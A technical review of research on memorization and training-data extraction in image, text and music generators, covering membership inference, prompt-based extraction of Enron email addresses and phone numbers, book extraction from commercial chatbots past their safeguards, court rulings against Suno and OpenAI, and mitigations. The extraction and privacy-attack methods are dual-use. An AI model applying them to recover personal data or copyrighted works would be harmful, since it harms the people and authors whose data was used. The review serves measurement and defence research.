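Kowalczuk and colleagues compare their 698 copies from 5,000 generated images with the earlier search of Stable Diffusion, which they say took 175 million images to find 50. This comparison overstates the difference. The earlier search found 109 copies in all, and 50 is only the number its researchers could identify without any false positives. The count of 5,000 also leaves out the 1.27 million passes that selected the candidates. In Kowalczuk's method, the tester already had each picture and entered part of it, so the method shows what the model memorized but wouldn't let an outsider recover an unknown image.

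The models and datasets were also very different. VAR-d30 has 2.1 billion weights and was trained on 1.27 million images, or about 1,650 weights per image. Stable Diffusion has fewer than six weights per image. Training the autoregressive models also took some 200 to 400 passes through ImageNet. Any of these factors could explain the difference in extraction, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the generation method.

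Membership inference allows a better comparison, because Kowalczuk and colleagues could run it on diffusion models also trained on ImageNet. For the autoregressive models, they compared the probabilities of an image's tokens with and without its class label. If the label raises the probabilities unusually far, the image was probably in the training data. With the cutoff set so that only 1 percent of unseen images passed, the test identified 94.57 percent of VAR-d30's training images. The best result for any diffusion model was 6.38 percent, from an existing attack that also uses the difference the label makes.

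| Model | Method | Weights | Identified by the strongest attack | Identified by a common attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-d16 | autoregressive | 0.3 billion | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| VAR-d24 | autoregressive | 1 billion | 25.4% | 2.2% |
| VAR-d30 | autoregressive | 2.1 billion | 94.6% | 5.0% |
| RAR-XXL | autoregressive | 1.5 billion | 49.8% | 5.7% |
| MAR-H | autoregressive with a diffusion module | 0.9 billion | 3.4% | 1.6% |
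| SiT-XL/2 | diffusion | 0.7 billion | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| DiMR-G/2R | diffusion | 1.1 billion | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The strongest attacks differ between the two kinds of model, so the gap might exist only because researchers have found better attacks on autoregressive models. Results also depend heavily on the attack when the model stays the same. Without the comparison between labeled and unlabeled images, the best attack on VAR-d30 identified only 17 percent of its training images.

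Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the same simple attack on every model. It uses only the training loss, the error that training reduces, and flags images whose loss is unusually low. Random guessing would identify 1 percent of the training images. The attack did no better on any diffusion model, but it identified 5.0 percent of VAR-d30's training images and 5.7 percent of RAR-XXL's. The researchers also pooled the losses of many images to test whether a whole collection had been in the training data. The test needed 40 images for VAR-d30 and at least 6,000 for every diffusion model.

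The common attack is weakest on diffusion models, so using it on every model doesn't make the test equally sensitive. An autoregressive model's loss combines its predictions for hundreds of tokens and is the same every time it is computed. A diffusion model's loss depends on the noise level and the noise, and the common attack drew each only once per image. Attacks designed for diffusion models choose the most revealing noise level and average over several draws.

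Better evidence comes from comparing VAR-d24 with DiMR-G/2R, a diffusion model of about the same size. The strongest attacks identified 25.4 percent of VAR-d24's training images but only 1.2 percent of DiMR-G/2R's, which is close to chance. Neither size nor repetition can explain this gap, because DiMR-G/2R was trained on ImageNet for about 800 passes, at least twice as many as any of the autoregressive models. At small sizes, however, the results for the two kinds of model overlap, and VAR-d16 revealed less about its training images than SiT-XL/2 did.

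Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that autoregressive models leak more than diffusion models because they give a probability for every token and learn from many predictions per image, whereas a diffusion model learns from one noisy version at a time. MAR generates its tokens by diffusion, so it gives no token probabilities. It was about as hard to attack as the diffusion models, which is consistent with the first reason.

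The support for the second reason has weakened. VAR makes ten rounds of predictions per image and RAR makes 256, and the researchers argue that VAR leaks less than a RAR model of similar size. The strongest attack originally identified 6.0 percent of VAR-d20's training images and 8.7 percent of RAR-L's. In February 2026 the researchers corrected an error that had removed the class label from about a tenth of the images in the VAR tests, and the figure for VAR-d20 rose to 9.3 percent, above RAR-L's.

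These results make it likely that the generation method affects how easily a tester can detect training images, but they don't establish whether it also affects copying. Testing this would require giving the ImageNet diffusion models a rough version of each picture, much like VAR's first 30 tokens, and judging the completed images by the same SSCD cutoff.

### Where image models store the copies

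In *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025) looked for the neurons responsible for the copies. They compared each neuron's strongest average response to any single training image, a, with its average response to all the others, b:

score = (a − b) / (a + b)

A neuron that responds with 9 to one photograph and averages 1 on the rest scores 0.8, while one that responds equally to every photograph scores 0. The high-scoring neurons were mostly in VAR's early layers when it generated its coarse grids, and in deeper layers when it generated the finer ones. In RAR, they were mostly in the middle and later layers.

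A neuron can respond strongly to one image without being what allows the model to copy it. To test whether the highest-scoring neurons contribute to copying, the researchers halved their weights and repeated the extraction. Halving the weights of the top 10 percent in VAR-d30 cut the number of copies from 672 to 110. In RAR-XXL, doing the same to the top 5 percent cut it from 75 to 26.

Image quality also fell. FID, a standard measure where lower is better, rose from 1.97 to 2.58 for VAR-d30 and from 1.48 to 5.12 for RAR-XXL. Some of the reduction in RAR-XXL's copying may therefore come from general damage to the model. VAR-d30's copying fell by 84 percent with far less loss of quality, so its high-scoring neurons probably do matter for reproducing training images.

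Kasliwal and colleagues used the same code as the original study but started with 75 copies from RAR-XXL instead of 36. They attribute the differences in results to the original team's distributed computing setup, which left out some images.

### Language models that fill in gaps

With diffusion language models, researchers can vary the position of the cue while still testing text. Wang and Asokan gave LLaDA and Dream 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and had them fill in the other 50. The models' original training data isn't public, so Wang and Asokan first trained both models further on 10,000 known text sequences, going through the set five times. The table shows the results for LLaDA, averaged over five training runs.

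| Tokens revealed | Passages completed exactly | Hidden tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| first 50 | 0.18% | 5.1% |
| last 50 | 0.17% | 5.3% |
| middle 50 | 0.12% | 8.1% |
| first 25 and last 25 | 0.41% | 8.3% |
| 50 at random positions | 0.37% | 56.2% |

Revealing both ends of a passage produced more than twice as many exact completions as revealing a prefix as long as both ends combined. Dream completed fewer passages overall but also did best with both ends, at 0.14 percent compared with 0.04 percent for a prefix. A test that used only prefixes would have missed more than half of what these models could reproduce.

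When half the tokens were hidden at random positions, LLaDA recovered 56 percent of them but completed hardly any passages. About three quarters of the hidden tokens in this test have a visible token right next to them, and grammar and common phrases will often be enough to fill such small gaps. A tester can therefore learn little about memorization from the 56 percent figure without comparing it with the figure for similar text from outside the training data.

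The two figures fit together because some passages are much easier to complete than others. If the model had the same 56 percent chance of getting each token right, it would get all 50 right about three times in ten trillion attempts. It actually completed about one passage in 270. The model must have had a much higher chance of getting each token right in those passages, because it had memorized them or because the wording was very predictable.

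Wang and Asokan also compared the diffusion models with Llama 2 7B, an autoregressive model of similar size. They trained all three further on the same 10,000 emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and measured how many email addresses from those emails each model could recover.

| Cue | Llama 2 7B | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| text before the address | 35.9% | 16.3% | 2.9% |
| text before it to generate 16 candidates, text after it to choose one | 49.9% | 23.4% | 4.7% |
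| all the text around the address | not tested | 40.5% | 10.8% |

Given only the preceding text, Llama 2, the autoregressive model, recovered more than twice as many addresses as either diffusion model. When LLaDA, one of the diffusion models, could also use the text after the address, it recovered more than Llama 2 had from the preceding text alone. Llama 2 can't fill gaps directly, but it can generate several candidates and pick the one that makes the following text most probable. With this method, it recovered more addresses than LLaDA.

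Before the extra training, LLaDA filled in only 1.4 percent of the email addresses and 0.3 percent of the phone numbers in the same emails. Afterward it filled in 40.5 and 28.9 percent. The researchers take this as proof that the models recall specific training strings, which is convincing for phone numbers but less so for email addresses. Addresses at one company often follow a fixed format, which a model could learn from other messages and use to work out an address from the person's name.

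Diffusion language models can also reconstruct a user's question from the answer. In one experiment, researchers trained LLaDA and Dream on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs and hid one half of each pair. Given the question, both models reproduced the answer exactly in just over 10 percent of cases. Given the answer, LLaDA reproduced the question in 3.4 percent of cases and Dream in 1.8 percent. An ordinary autoregressive model has no direct way to do this because it generates text only from left to right.

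In these experiments the autoregressive model generally memorized more, or at least revealed more, than the diffusion models. But the models also differ in architecture and original training data, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the prompt. Prefix tests, which were designed for autoregressive models, make diffusion models look safer than they are.

### Captions and text embeddings

The more specific a caption is, the better it works as a cue. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) cites Somepalli and colleagues' finding that specific captions are a major cause of copying. Kowalczuk and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They tested a version of VAR that takes captions instead of class labels, and their attack identified 6.1 percent of its training images, compared with 3.1 percent for the standard model of the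 same size. However, the attack compares results with and without the cue, so a more detailed cue also gives the attack more information to use.

Kim and No investigated which part of the caption triggers a copy. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP to turn every prompt into 77 vectors. CLIP adds a start marker before the prompt and an end marker after it, then fills the remaining places by repeating the end marker. A 20-token prompt is therefore followed by an end marker and 55 more copies of it. Each vector can include information from everything before it, and CLIP's training makes the vector at the first end marker a summary of the whole prompt. The filler vectors are nearly identical to that one, so the image model receives almost the same summary dozens of times.

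The researchers collected 458 prompts that reliably made the model reproduce a training image. They replaced some of the prompts' vectors with zeros, generated new pictures, and used SSCD to compare these with the pictures from the unchanged prompts. They counted a new picture as a copy if it scored above 0.5.

| Vectors removed | Similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| the words of the prompt | 0.42 |
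| the first end marker | 0.95 |
| the filler | 0.07 |
| the first end marker and the filler | 0.04 |

Removing the word vectors left much of the copied picture in place, while removing the filler, which repeats CLIP's summary of the prompt, eliminated it. The words still matter because CLIP builds the summary from them, but the image model then gets most of what it needs for the copy from the repeated summary. All the previously known prompts that trigger copies have fewer than 40 tokens, so each leaves room for more than 30 repetitions.

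Removing vectors can also damage a picture, which lowers its similarity score even if the model has memorized the original. The researchers therefore tried a milder change, filling the empty places with exclamation marks. Similarity fell to 0.14, and to 0.08 when they also removed the end marker. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, the same changes hardly affected image quality or how well the pictures matched the prompt, so they are unlikely to have simply broken the model.

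Kim and No also use their finding to explain why Stable Diffusion 2.1, which pads prompts with a different token, makes far fewer exact copies than version 1.4. The padding may be only part of the reason, because version 2.1 also has a new text encoder, and others have credited the improvement to the removal of duplicates from its training data. The second generation of the model still copies some images. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested version 2.0 on 219 prompts that earlier researchers had found to trigger memorized images.

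Joo and colleagues studied how the image model distributes its attention over the prompt. At each step, every region of the picture receives a weighted average of the text vectors. Earlier studies found that when a prompt triggers a copy, most of the weight falls on a few positions. Joo and colleagues spread the weight over neighboring positions during the first few steps. They also doubled the weight of the prompt's words and cut the weight of the filler to a tenth.

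If all the weight falls on a single word, the narrowest smoothing leaves about 0.40 of it there and moves the rest to nearby words. Doubling then raises that word's weight to about 0.80 and the total for all the words to 2. The prompt as a whole now has more influence on the picture, but that word has less than before.

On 500 prompts that trigger copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4, doubling the weight of the words made the pictures match the prompts better, while their similarity to the training images stayed about the same. A prompt can therefore strongly influence a picture without bringing back the training image, as long as that influence doesn't depend on a few positions. The same settings also reduced copying in DeepFloyd IF, an image model with a different text encoder, so the effect isn't limited to Stable Diffusion's encoder, CLIP.

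### Lyrics as a cue for songs

Lyrics fall between a caption and a prefix. They are an exact part of the training example, because the singer on the recording sings them, and they determine how many syllables each line has and roughly where the stresses fall. But they contain no notes, so a song model that produces the original melody from the lyrics must have learned the melody in training.

Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Encoder*, studied how much a song model can infer from lyrics. They gave ACE-Step 1.5, an open song generator, the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs by 100 artists, with any mention of the artist's own name replaced. They trained a simple classifier to predict the artist from the vectors the model computed. The classifier was right 34.4 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent by chance and 8.5 percent for a classifier that only counted words.

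Some of this information reached the music. A classifier given only the generated songs identified the right artist 10.9 percent of the time, compared with 44.9 percent for the original recordings. This suggests that lyrics alone can push a model toward music that resembles a particular artist's, but it doesn't show that the model copied any songs. The classifiers might also pick up on differences in genre, although they still did better than chance when comparing artists within one genre. ACE-Step's training data isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether it included these songs.

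The evidence for YuE is more direct. Its developers found no substantial copying in their own check, but Vohra and colleagues report that Roh and colleagues later got the model to reproduce songs by entering the songs' lyrics. Other research found that altered lyrics can sometimes work too. The developers' check also used lyrics, but it could easily have missed a small number of copied outputs. Well-known songs also probably appear more often in the training data than the average song.

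### GEMA v Suno

On July 31, 2026, a court in Munich ruled that Suno had memorized six well-known songs. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, had brought the case. The judgment of Munich Regional Court I (2026) covers versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model and these works:

- "Atemlos durch die Nacht"
- "Rasputin"
- "Daddy Cool"
- "Big in Japan"
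- "Forever Young"
- the chorus of "Mambo No. 5"

GEMA's employees and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices" for "Forever Young". The prompts didn't specify a melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement, and the dispute was about these parts of the songs, not the lyrics.

Suno had trained its model on millions of complete recordings from YouTube, including the six songs, combined with lyrics, titles and genres from public websites. GEMA's prompts therefore gave the model much the same description that had accompanied each recording in training. Researchers similarly prompted Stable Diffusion with its training captions in 2023.

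The court inferred memorization by comparing the songs with Suno's output. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026), it held that the output doesn't have to be identical to the song if the prompts are simple and leave the musical content open. The judges also relied on the fact that the networks always compute the same result from the same input, with any randomness added afterward. They compared the music themselves and refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert. They considered the original still recognizable despite small changes, such as a minor sixth in place of a major sixth.

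SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), a law firm's summary of the ruling, adds that the court held Suno, not its users, responsible for the output because such open prompts don't control what the model produces. The court also found that storing the songs in the model's weights counts as copying them under German law. As of mid-August 2026, Suno could still appeal.

The same court had reasoned this way about text in November 2025, when it ruled for GEMA against OpenAI over song lyrics. A headnote to that judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), states that a court can establish memorization by comparing a work with the output of a simple prompt. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* notes that OpenAI has appealed.

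One strength of the comparison as evidence of memorization is that nobody disputed that the songs were in the training data, which researchers who test commercial models can rarely establish. Lyrics also leave so much of the music open that a close match in melody, harmony and rhythm is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But the court didn't use a control. GEMA could have entered the lyrics of songs released after Suno's training and checked how often the output resembled those songs. The comparison also can't show whether the model learned a song from the original recording or from one of the many cover versions that probably exist on YouTube.

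The number of attempts doesn't show how often a prompt produces a recognizable copy. GEMA entered the prompt for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" 176 times and the one for "Big in Japan" 124 times, while the other songs took between 4 and 14 attempts. Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so GEMA could choose from as many as 352 versions of "Atemlos". GEMA said that it submitted the clearest example and that other versions also infringed. The chance of getting a recognizable copy could therefore be much higher than one in 352, but calculating it would require knowing how many of the other recordings matched.

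The number of prompts did affect one of GEMA's claims. German law gives authors a separate right to make a work available to the public at a time each person chooses. The court rejected the claim under that right because someone who may have to enter the same prompt 176 times can't choose when to hear the song. GEMA won on a broader right of communication to the public instead.

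## How sampling changes what comes out

Suno, like most generators, adds randomness to its output, so GEMA could enter the same prompt 176 times and get new recordings each time. A training item may appear on one attempt and not on the next. How often a model reproduces the item depends on the sampling rule as well as the weights, and the chance of getting at least one copy grows with the number of attempts.

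### Extraction probability

Under greedy decoding, a language model always continues a given prefix in the same way, so an extraction test can only show whether or not the model reproduces the target suffix. Under sampling, every possible continuation has a probability. The extraction probability p is the chance that a single sampled output reproduces the target suffix, and it equals the product of the suffix's token probabilities.

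Under greedy decoding, Llama 1 13B failed to complete a passage from *The Great Gatsby* verbatim and produced a slightly different version. Cooper and colleagues calculated that when the model samples from its 40 most probable tokens, it has a 0.1431 probability of producing Fitzgerald's exact words, or about one in seven. Including the greedy output and one other near-copy raises the probability to 0.3579.

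A single token can be enough to stop greedy decoding from reproducing a memorized passage. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. At 49 of the 50 steps, the correct token was the most likely one. At the 37th step it was the second most likely, so greedy decoding took a different token and the rest of the continuation no longer matched the original. Sampling would reproduce the whole passage 16.2 percent of the time.

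The same researchers compared the two methods on 10,000 Enron emails. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent of them from Pythia 2.8B, while top-k sampling with k = 40 could produce 9.04 percent given enough attempts. It can't produce the rest, because it never picks a token outside the 40 most probable. Few of the extra matches are likely to be lucky guesses. With 500,000 attempts per email, the model had at least a 90 percent chance of producing 4.4 percent of the training emails but only 0.3 percent of comparable emails from outside the training data.

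For a user who makes only a few attempts, however, the greedy rate can overstate the risk of extraction. The share of emails with at least a 50% chance of being extracted came close to the greedy rate only after about 17 attempts per email. Greedy tests can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo leaked more under sampling, whatever the number of attempts.

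Sampling settings can affect verbatim copying as much as the choice of model does. Many systems have a temperature setting T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 50 steps, and a single alternative has 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the chance of an exact copy is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 percent. At 0.5, the correct token's probability rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988, and the chance of an exact copy rises to 54 percent. At 2, the chance of an exact copy falls to about one in 1.8 million.

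### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has a chance p of reproducing the target, it has a chance 1 − p of failing. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

Pr(at least one copy in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small.

| Extraction probability | Attempts for a 95 percent chance of a copy |
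|---|---|
| 0.1431 (the *Gatsby* passage) | 20 |
| 0.01 | about 300 |
| 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| 10⁻²¹ | about 3 × 10²¹ |
| 10⁻²⁷ | about 3 × 10²⁷ |

If a prompt has a 0.001 probability of producing a copy of a training example, one person who enters it is unlikely to get the copy, but if a million people entered it, about a thousand of them would.

The last two rows show the highest and lowest probability cutoffs that Cooper and colleagues used. They counted a passage from a book as memorized by Llama 3.1 70B if the model's probability of generating it was above the cutoff. A 50-token passage reaches 10⁻²⁷ if its tokens have an average probability of 0.29. Even for a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95 percent chance of generating it at a thousand attempts per second.

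The researchers therefore call a passage extractably memorized only if it also has a high chance of appearing within a realistic number of attempts. By their test, Llama 3.1 70B memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But with 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could expect to extract only 12.3 percent of the book word for word, or 18.7 percent allowing for small changes.

### Finding near-verbatim copies with beam search

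Measuring the chance of a near-verbatim copy by sampling takes a lot of computation. Cooper and colleagues estimate that reliably measuring a probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples per passage. Adding up the probabilities of all the variants is also impractical, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token passage.

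Their alternative, decoding-constrained beam search, keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations of the prefix. At each step it extends each one with its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 most probable. At the last step it keeps all 800 and adds up the probabilities of those within five token edits of the target. The sum is a lower bound, because the search may have dropped other near-copies at earlier steps. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

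The search works well for memorized text because each token in such text is nearly always the model's first choice. Any token that isn't the first choice has a probability of at most 0.5, so a passage with ten of them has a probability below one in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098). For the *Gatsby* passage, the search found near-copies with a total probability of 0.716, five times that of the exact text.

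The researchers also applied it to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B:

| Test | Exact copies | Copies within five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| extraction probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates for Wikipedia text from after the training cutoff stayed close to zero in every version of the test.

An exact test can miss a passage that the model reproduces most of the time. In Llama 2 70B, 1,606 overlapping passages from *The Great Gatsby* passed the 0.001 probability threshold only when the researchers allowed small edits, and 1,289 of those had no chance of appearing exactly. Many differed from the book only in details such as the spacing around a dash. One passage had an exact probability below the threshold but a near-verbatim probability of 0.863. The smallest Llama 2 model had only 76 passages that passed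 only with edits allowed, so exact tests may understate how much memorization grows with model size.

### Extracting books

In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues used extraction probabilities to compare 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that Meta used to train its Llama models. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, used the first 50 tokens as the prefix, and calculated the probability that the model would generate the other 50, the suffix. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one suffix whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

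Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books, but some had memorized large parts of some books. The table shows coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* for three models trained on Books3.

| Model | Probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

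For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, coverage was below 0.4 percent in all three models. An average over the whole collection hides these differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6 percent of random Books3 passages with a probability of at least 0.001, but almost all of *1984* met that threshold. Coverage of *The Alchemist* also varied among models of similar size, from 49.1 percent in Llama 3.1 70B to 5.8 percent in Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9 percent in DeepSeek V1 67B. Outsiders don't know how often each developer's training data contained the book, so repetition could explain much of that gap.

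The 200 books aren't a representative sample. The researchers picked half at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by plaintiffs in the case against Meta. Measuring coverage also requires the tester to supply the real text before every passage, and so to own the book. *Harry Potter* is an exception, because Llama 3.1 70B needed only its first few words. To generate the rest, the researchers used ordinary beam search and inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. The result scored 0.992 on a word-matching scale where 1 is a perfect copy.

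Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing books, but these don't always work. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that four models from 2025 each generated thousands of words of the same *Harry Potter* book almost verbatim.

| Model | Longest near-verbatim block |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9,070 words |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6,658 words |
| Grok 3 | 6,337 words |
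| GPT-4.1 | 821 words |

GPT-4.1 produced about 3,200 words in all, or 4.0 percent of the book. Grok 3 produced about 3,700 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 1.3 percent of that much longer novel. These percentages measure long blocks of generated text, so they aren't comparable with coverage, which counts 50-token passages that a model could produce after the correct prefix.

Courts disagree about whether a model that can produce a work contains a copy of it. In 2025, the Munich court decided that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics. The same year, the English High Court ruled in Getty Images' lawsuit that Stable Diffusion didn't contain copies of the company's photographs. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to find a copy only where extraction is straightforward. Under that test, a very low extraction probability would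 help the developer even if the model had clearly memorized the work.

### The number of steps in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model can fill in several tokens in one step, but it then samples each one independently of the others. Suppose two hidden words are equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles". If the model samples both words at once, it produces "New York" a quarter of the time and "New Angeles" just as often. If it samples the first word and then predicts the second, it produces "New York" half the time.

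The chance of an exact copy should therefore rise with the number of steps. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that splitting the same filling order into smaller steps never lowers this chance, as long as seeing more of the correct text never makes the remaining tokens less likely. They also tested a model with 1.1 billion weights on 200 partly hidden passages, generating each 10,000 times at several step counts. Exact recovery became more common with more steps.

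In an unusually fair comparison of generation methods, the same researchers trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model of the same size on the same web text, with the same tokenizer, and then trained both for one pass over the Enron emails. They also trained LLaDA, which has eight billion weights, for one pass over the emails. They then prompted each model with the 100 tokens preceding each of 3,000 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers. The table counts the items that a model had at least an even chance of producing at least once in 10,000 attempts, or a probability of about 0.00007 or more per attempt.

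| Model | Tokens filled in per step | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| autoregressive, 1.1 billion weights | one | 213 | 5 |
| diffusion, 1.1 billion weights | all | 0 | 0 |
| diffusion, 1.1 billion weights | one | 16 | 0 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion weights | all | 9 | 7 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion weights | one | 179 | 23 |

Data, size and tokenization can't explain the difference between the two smaller models, so the generation method affects how much a prefix test extracts. It may affect total memorization less. The autoregressive model was trained to continue a prefix, which is what the test requires, and Wang and Asokan's results for LLaDA show that a diffusion model can recover far more when it is also given the text after the missing passage.

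### Starting noise and guidance in image models

An image diffusion model gets its randomness mainly from the starting noise, which is set by a number called the seed. A new seed gives a new picture for most prompts, but many seeds give nearly the same picture when the prompt is memorized. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, by Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, used this similarity to find copies of training images in Stable Diffusion. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) explains mathematically how different seeds lead to nearly the same picture, assuming that the network makes the best possible prediction at every step.

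From a noisy image x′ and its estimate of the noise, the network's implied guess at the finished image is

clean prediction = (x′ − √(1 − aₜ) × estimated noise) / √aₜ

At the first step, aₜ is close to 0, so dividing by its square root magnifies any error in the noise estimate. If aₜ is 0.005, the error becomes about 14 times larger. For most training images, the network's estimate isn't nearly accurate enough to recover the picture from almost pure noise. But if training has made the error for one image and its caption small enough, the clean prediction is already close to that image at the first step, whatever the seed.

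Without the prompt, the network has almost nothing to go on at this point, and its best guess is close to the average of all the training images, μ. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference between the two predictions. If x* is the memorized image and w is the guidance weight, the guided prediction is approximately

μ + w(x* − μ)

Suppose one value averages 0.1 over the training set and is 0.3 in the memorized image. A weight of 7.5 gives 0.1 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.6, which overshoots the memorized value but moves the picture strongly toward that image and away from the average.

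The next step starts from the altered picture, so even the prediction made without the prompt can pick up traces of the memorized image. If both predictions reach x* by the last step, guidance has no difference to amplify, and the output is a copy despite the early overshoot. If they still differ slightly, guidance adds w − 1 times that difference to the error.

In *Steering Away from Memorization*, Karnik, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a memorized prompt for a podcast image and turned text guidance off after a few steps. Two steps of guidance were enough to reproduce the training image. One prompt can't show how common this is, but the result suggests that a system should intervene very early to prevent a copy.

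Karnik and colleagues trained a small controller to steer image models away from copying training images. When the predictions with and without the prompt differ by an unusually large amount, the controller slightly changes the vectors that represent the prompt. In their tests on several open image models, it balanced variety, image quality and faithfulness to the prompt better than earlier methods. However, a large difference can occur without copying, and Kim and colleagues show that agreement between two predictions doesn't prove that the model has reproduced a training image.

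### Images that ordinary sampling rarely shows

Some memorized images are very stable once the model reaches them, but sampling from random noise seldom reaches them. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado and colleagues detected such images by starting from the training picture itself. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) presents a way to reach some of them without the training data or a caption.

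One method adds a controlled amount of noise to an image, removes it with the model, and repeats the process on the result thousands of times. A picture that persists through many cycles may be memorized. With little noise, Stable Diffusion 1.4 settled on blank images or simple moving patterns. With more noise, it produced logos and web page templates, and with still more, detailed scenes.

One run of 10,000 cycles began with an unrelated photograph and used no prompt. The output settled on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles, and later on a room with a white couch. The furniture stayed the same while the artwork on the walls kept changing. A reverse image search found both rooms on shopping sites, where sellers paste different pictures onto the same background. Earlier research had traced these two scenes to duplicated training images, which confirms that the method finds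 real copies.

Those scenes are also among the images that Stable Diffusion copies most often when given prompts, so they don't show that the method can recover an image that appeared only once in the training data. The method requires control over the noise at intermediate steps, which someone typing prompts into a website doesn't have. It is more useful for checking a model as a developer than for measuring what ordinary users will see.

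### Steering audio away from its training data

A system can also check for copying while it generates. Messina, Ronchini and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Replication in Text-to-Audio Generative Diffusion Models Through Anti-Memorization Guidance*, adapted a method from image generation to Stable Audio Open. At each of 100 denoising steps, the system estimates the finished sound and uses CLAP embeddings to find the most similar of 6,000 training tracks. If the similarity σ passes a threshold between 0.4 and 0.5, the system makes up to three adjustments:

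- It weakens the guidance from the user's prompt, reducing the weight from 7 to 7 − 6σ.
- It steers away from the caption of the similar track.
- It changes the noise estimate in the direction that lowers σ.

The researchers grouped the 6,000 tracks into 60 clusters and took one prompt from the densest part of each, because they expected these prompts to be the most likely to trigger memorization.

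| Adjustments used | CLAP similarity to training audio | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| weaker prompt guidance | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| away from the similar track's caption | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| away from the similar track's sound | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| all three | 0.40 | 0.14 |

Steering away from the sound accounts for nearly all of the reduction. Adding the other two adjustments barely reduced similarity further but lowered the score for matching the prompt by another 0.06. With all three adjustments, that score fell by more than half, although Messina and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't compromise the match with the prompt. Most automatic measures of sound quality improved, but one, Kernel Audio Distance, worsened slightly from 17.2 to 18.3. No listeners judged the results.

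The evidence that the method prevents copying is weaker than the drop in similarity suggests. The system lowers CLAP similarity directly, so a lower score is almost guaranteed. Similarity measured with a second embedding, MERT, fell only from 0.95 to 0.89. Both embeddings missed most of the reproductions in the MixAudio audit, and a change in timbre could lower the score even if the melody stayed the same. The researchers also didn't confirm how many of the original outputs were copies.

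### Comparing sampling tests across media

The formula for repeated attempts applies to any medium, and it shows that some tests reveal little. In the MixAudio audit, the one clear copy recurred in all eight attempts with new seeds. That result would have had less than a 5 percent chance if the extraction probability were below about 69 percent. Without the surrounding music, no copy appeared in eight attempts, but that would happen 5 percent of the time even if the probability were 31 percent.

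The formula also shows a mismatch between the thresholds used in text and image studies. Recent text studies count a passage as extracted if the model produces it with a probability as low as 0.1 percent, while the search of Stable Diffusion required at least ten nearly identical images out of 500. A caption that produced a copy 1 percent of the time would yield five copies on average, and would reach ten only about 3 percent of the time. The image search could therefore have missed many items that would count as extracted in the text studies.

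Autoregressive image and music models output token probabilities, so researchers could also calculate extraction probabilities for them. The published tests of MusicGen, VAR and RAR used greedy decoding and recorded only whether one continuation matched. Beam search could also help, but for music, researchers would have to convert the candidates into sound before comparing them, since different tokens can sound the same. The results on step counts may also apply to VAR, which chooses all the tokens of a grid at once. When VAR samples, choosing tokens this way should make exact copies less likely unless each token's probability is close to 1, but the extraction tests didn't measure this effect.

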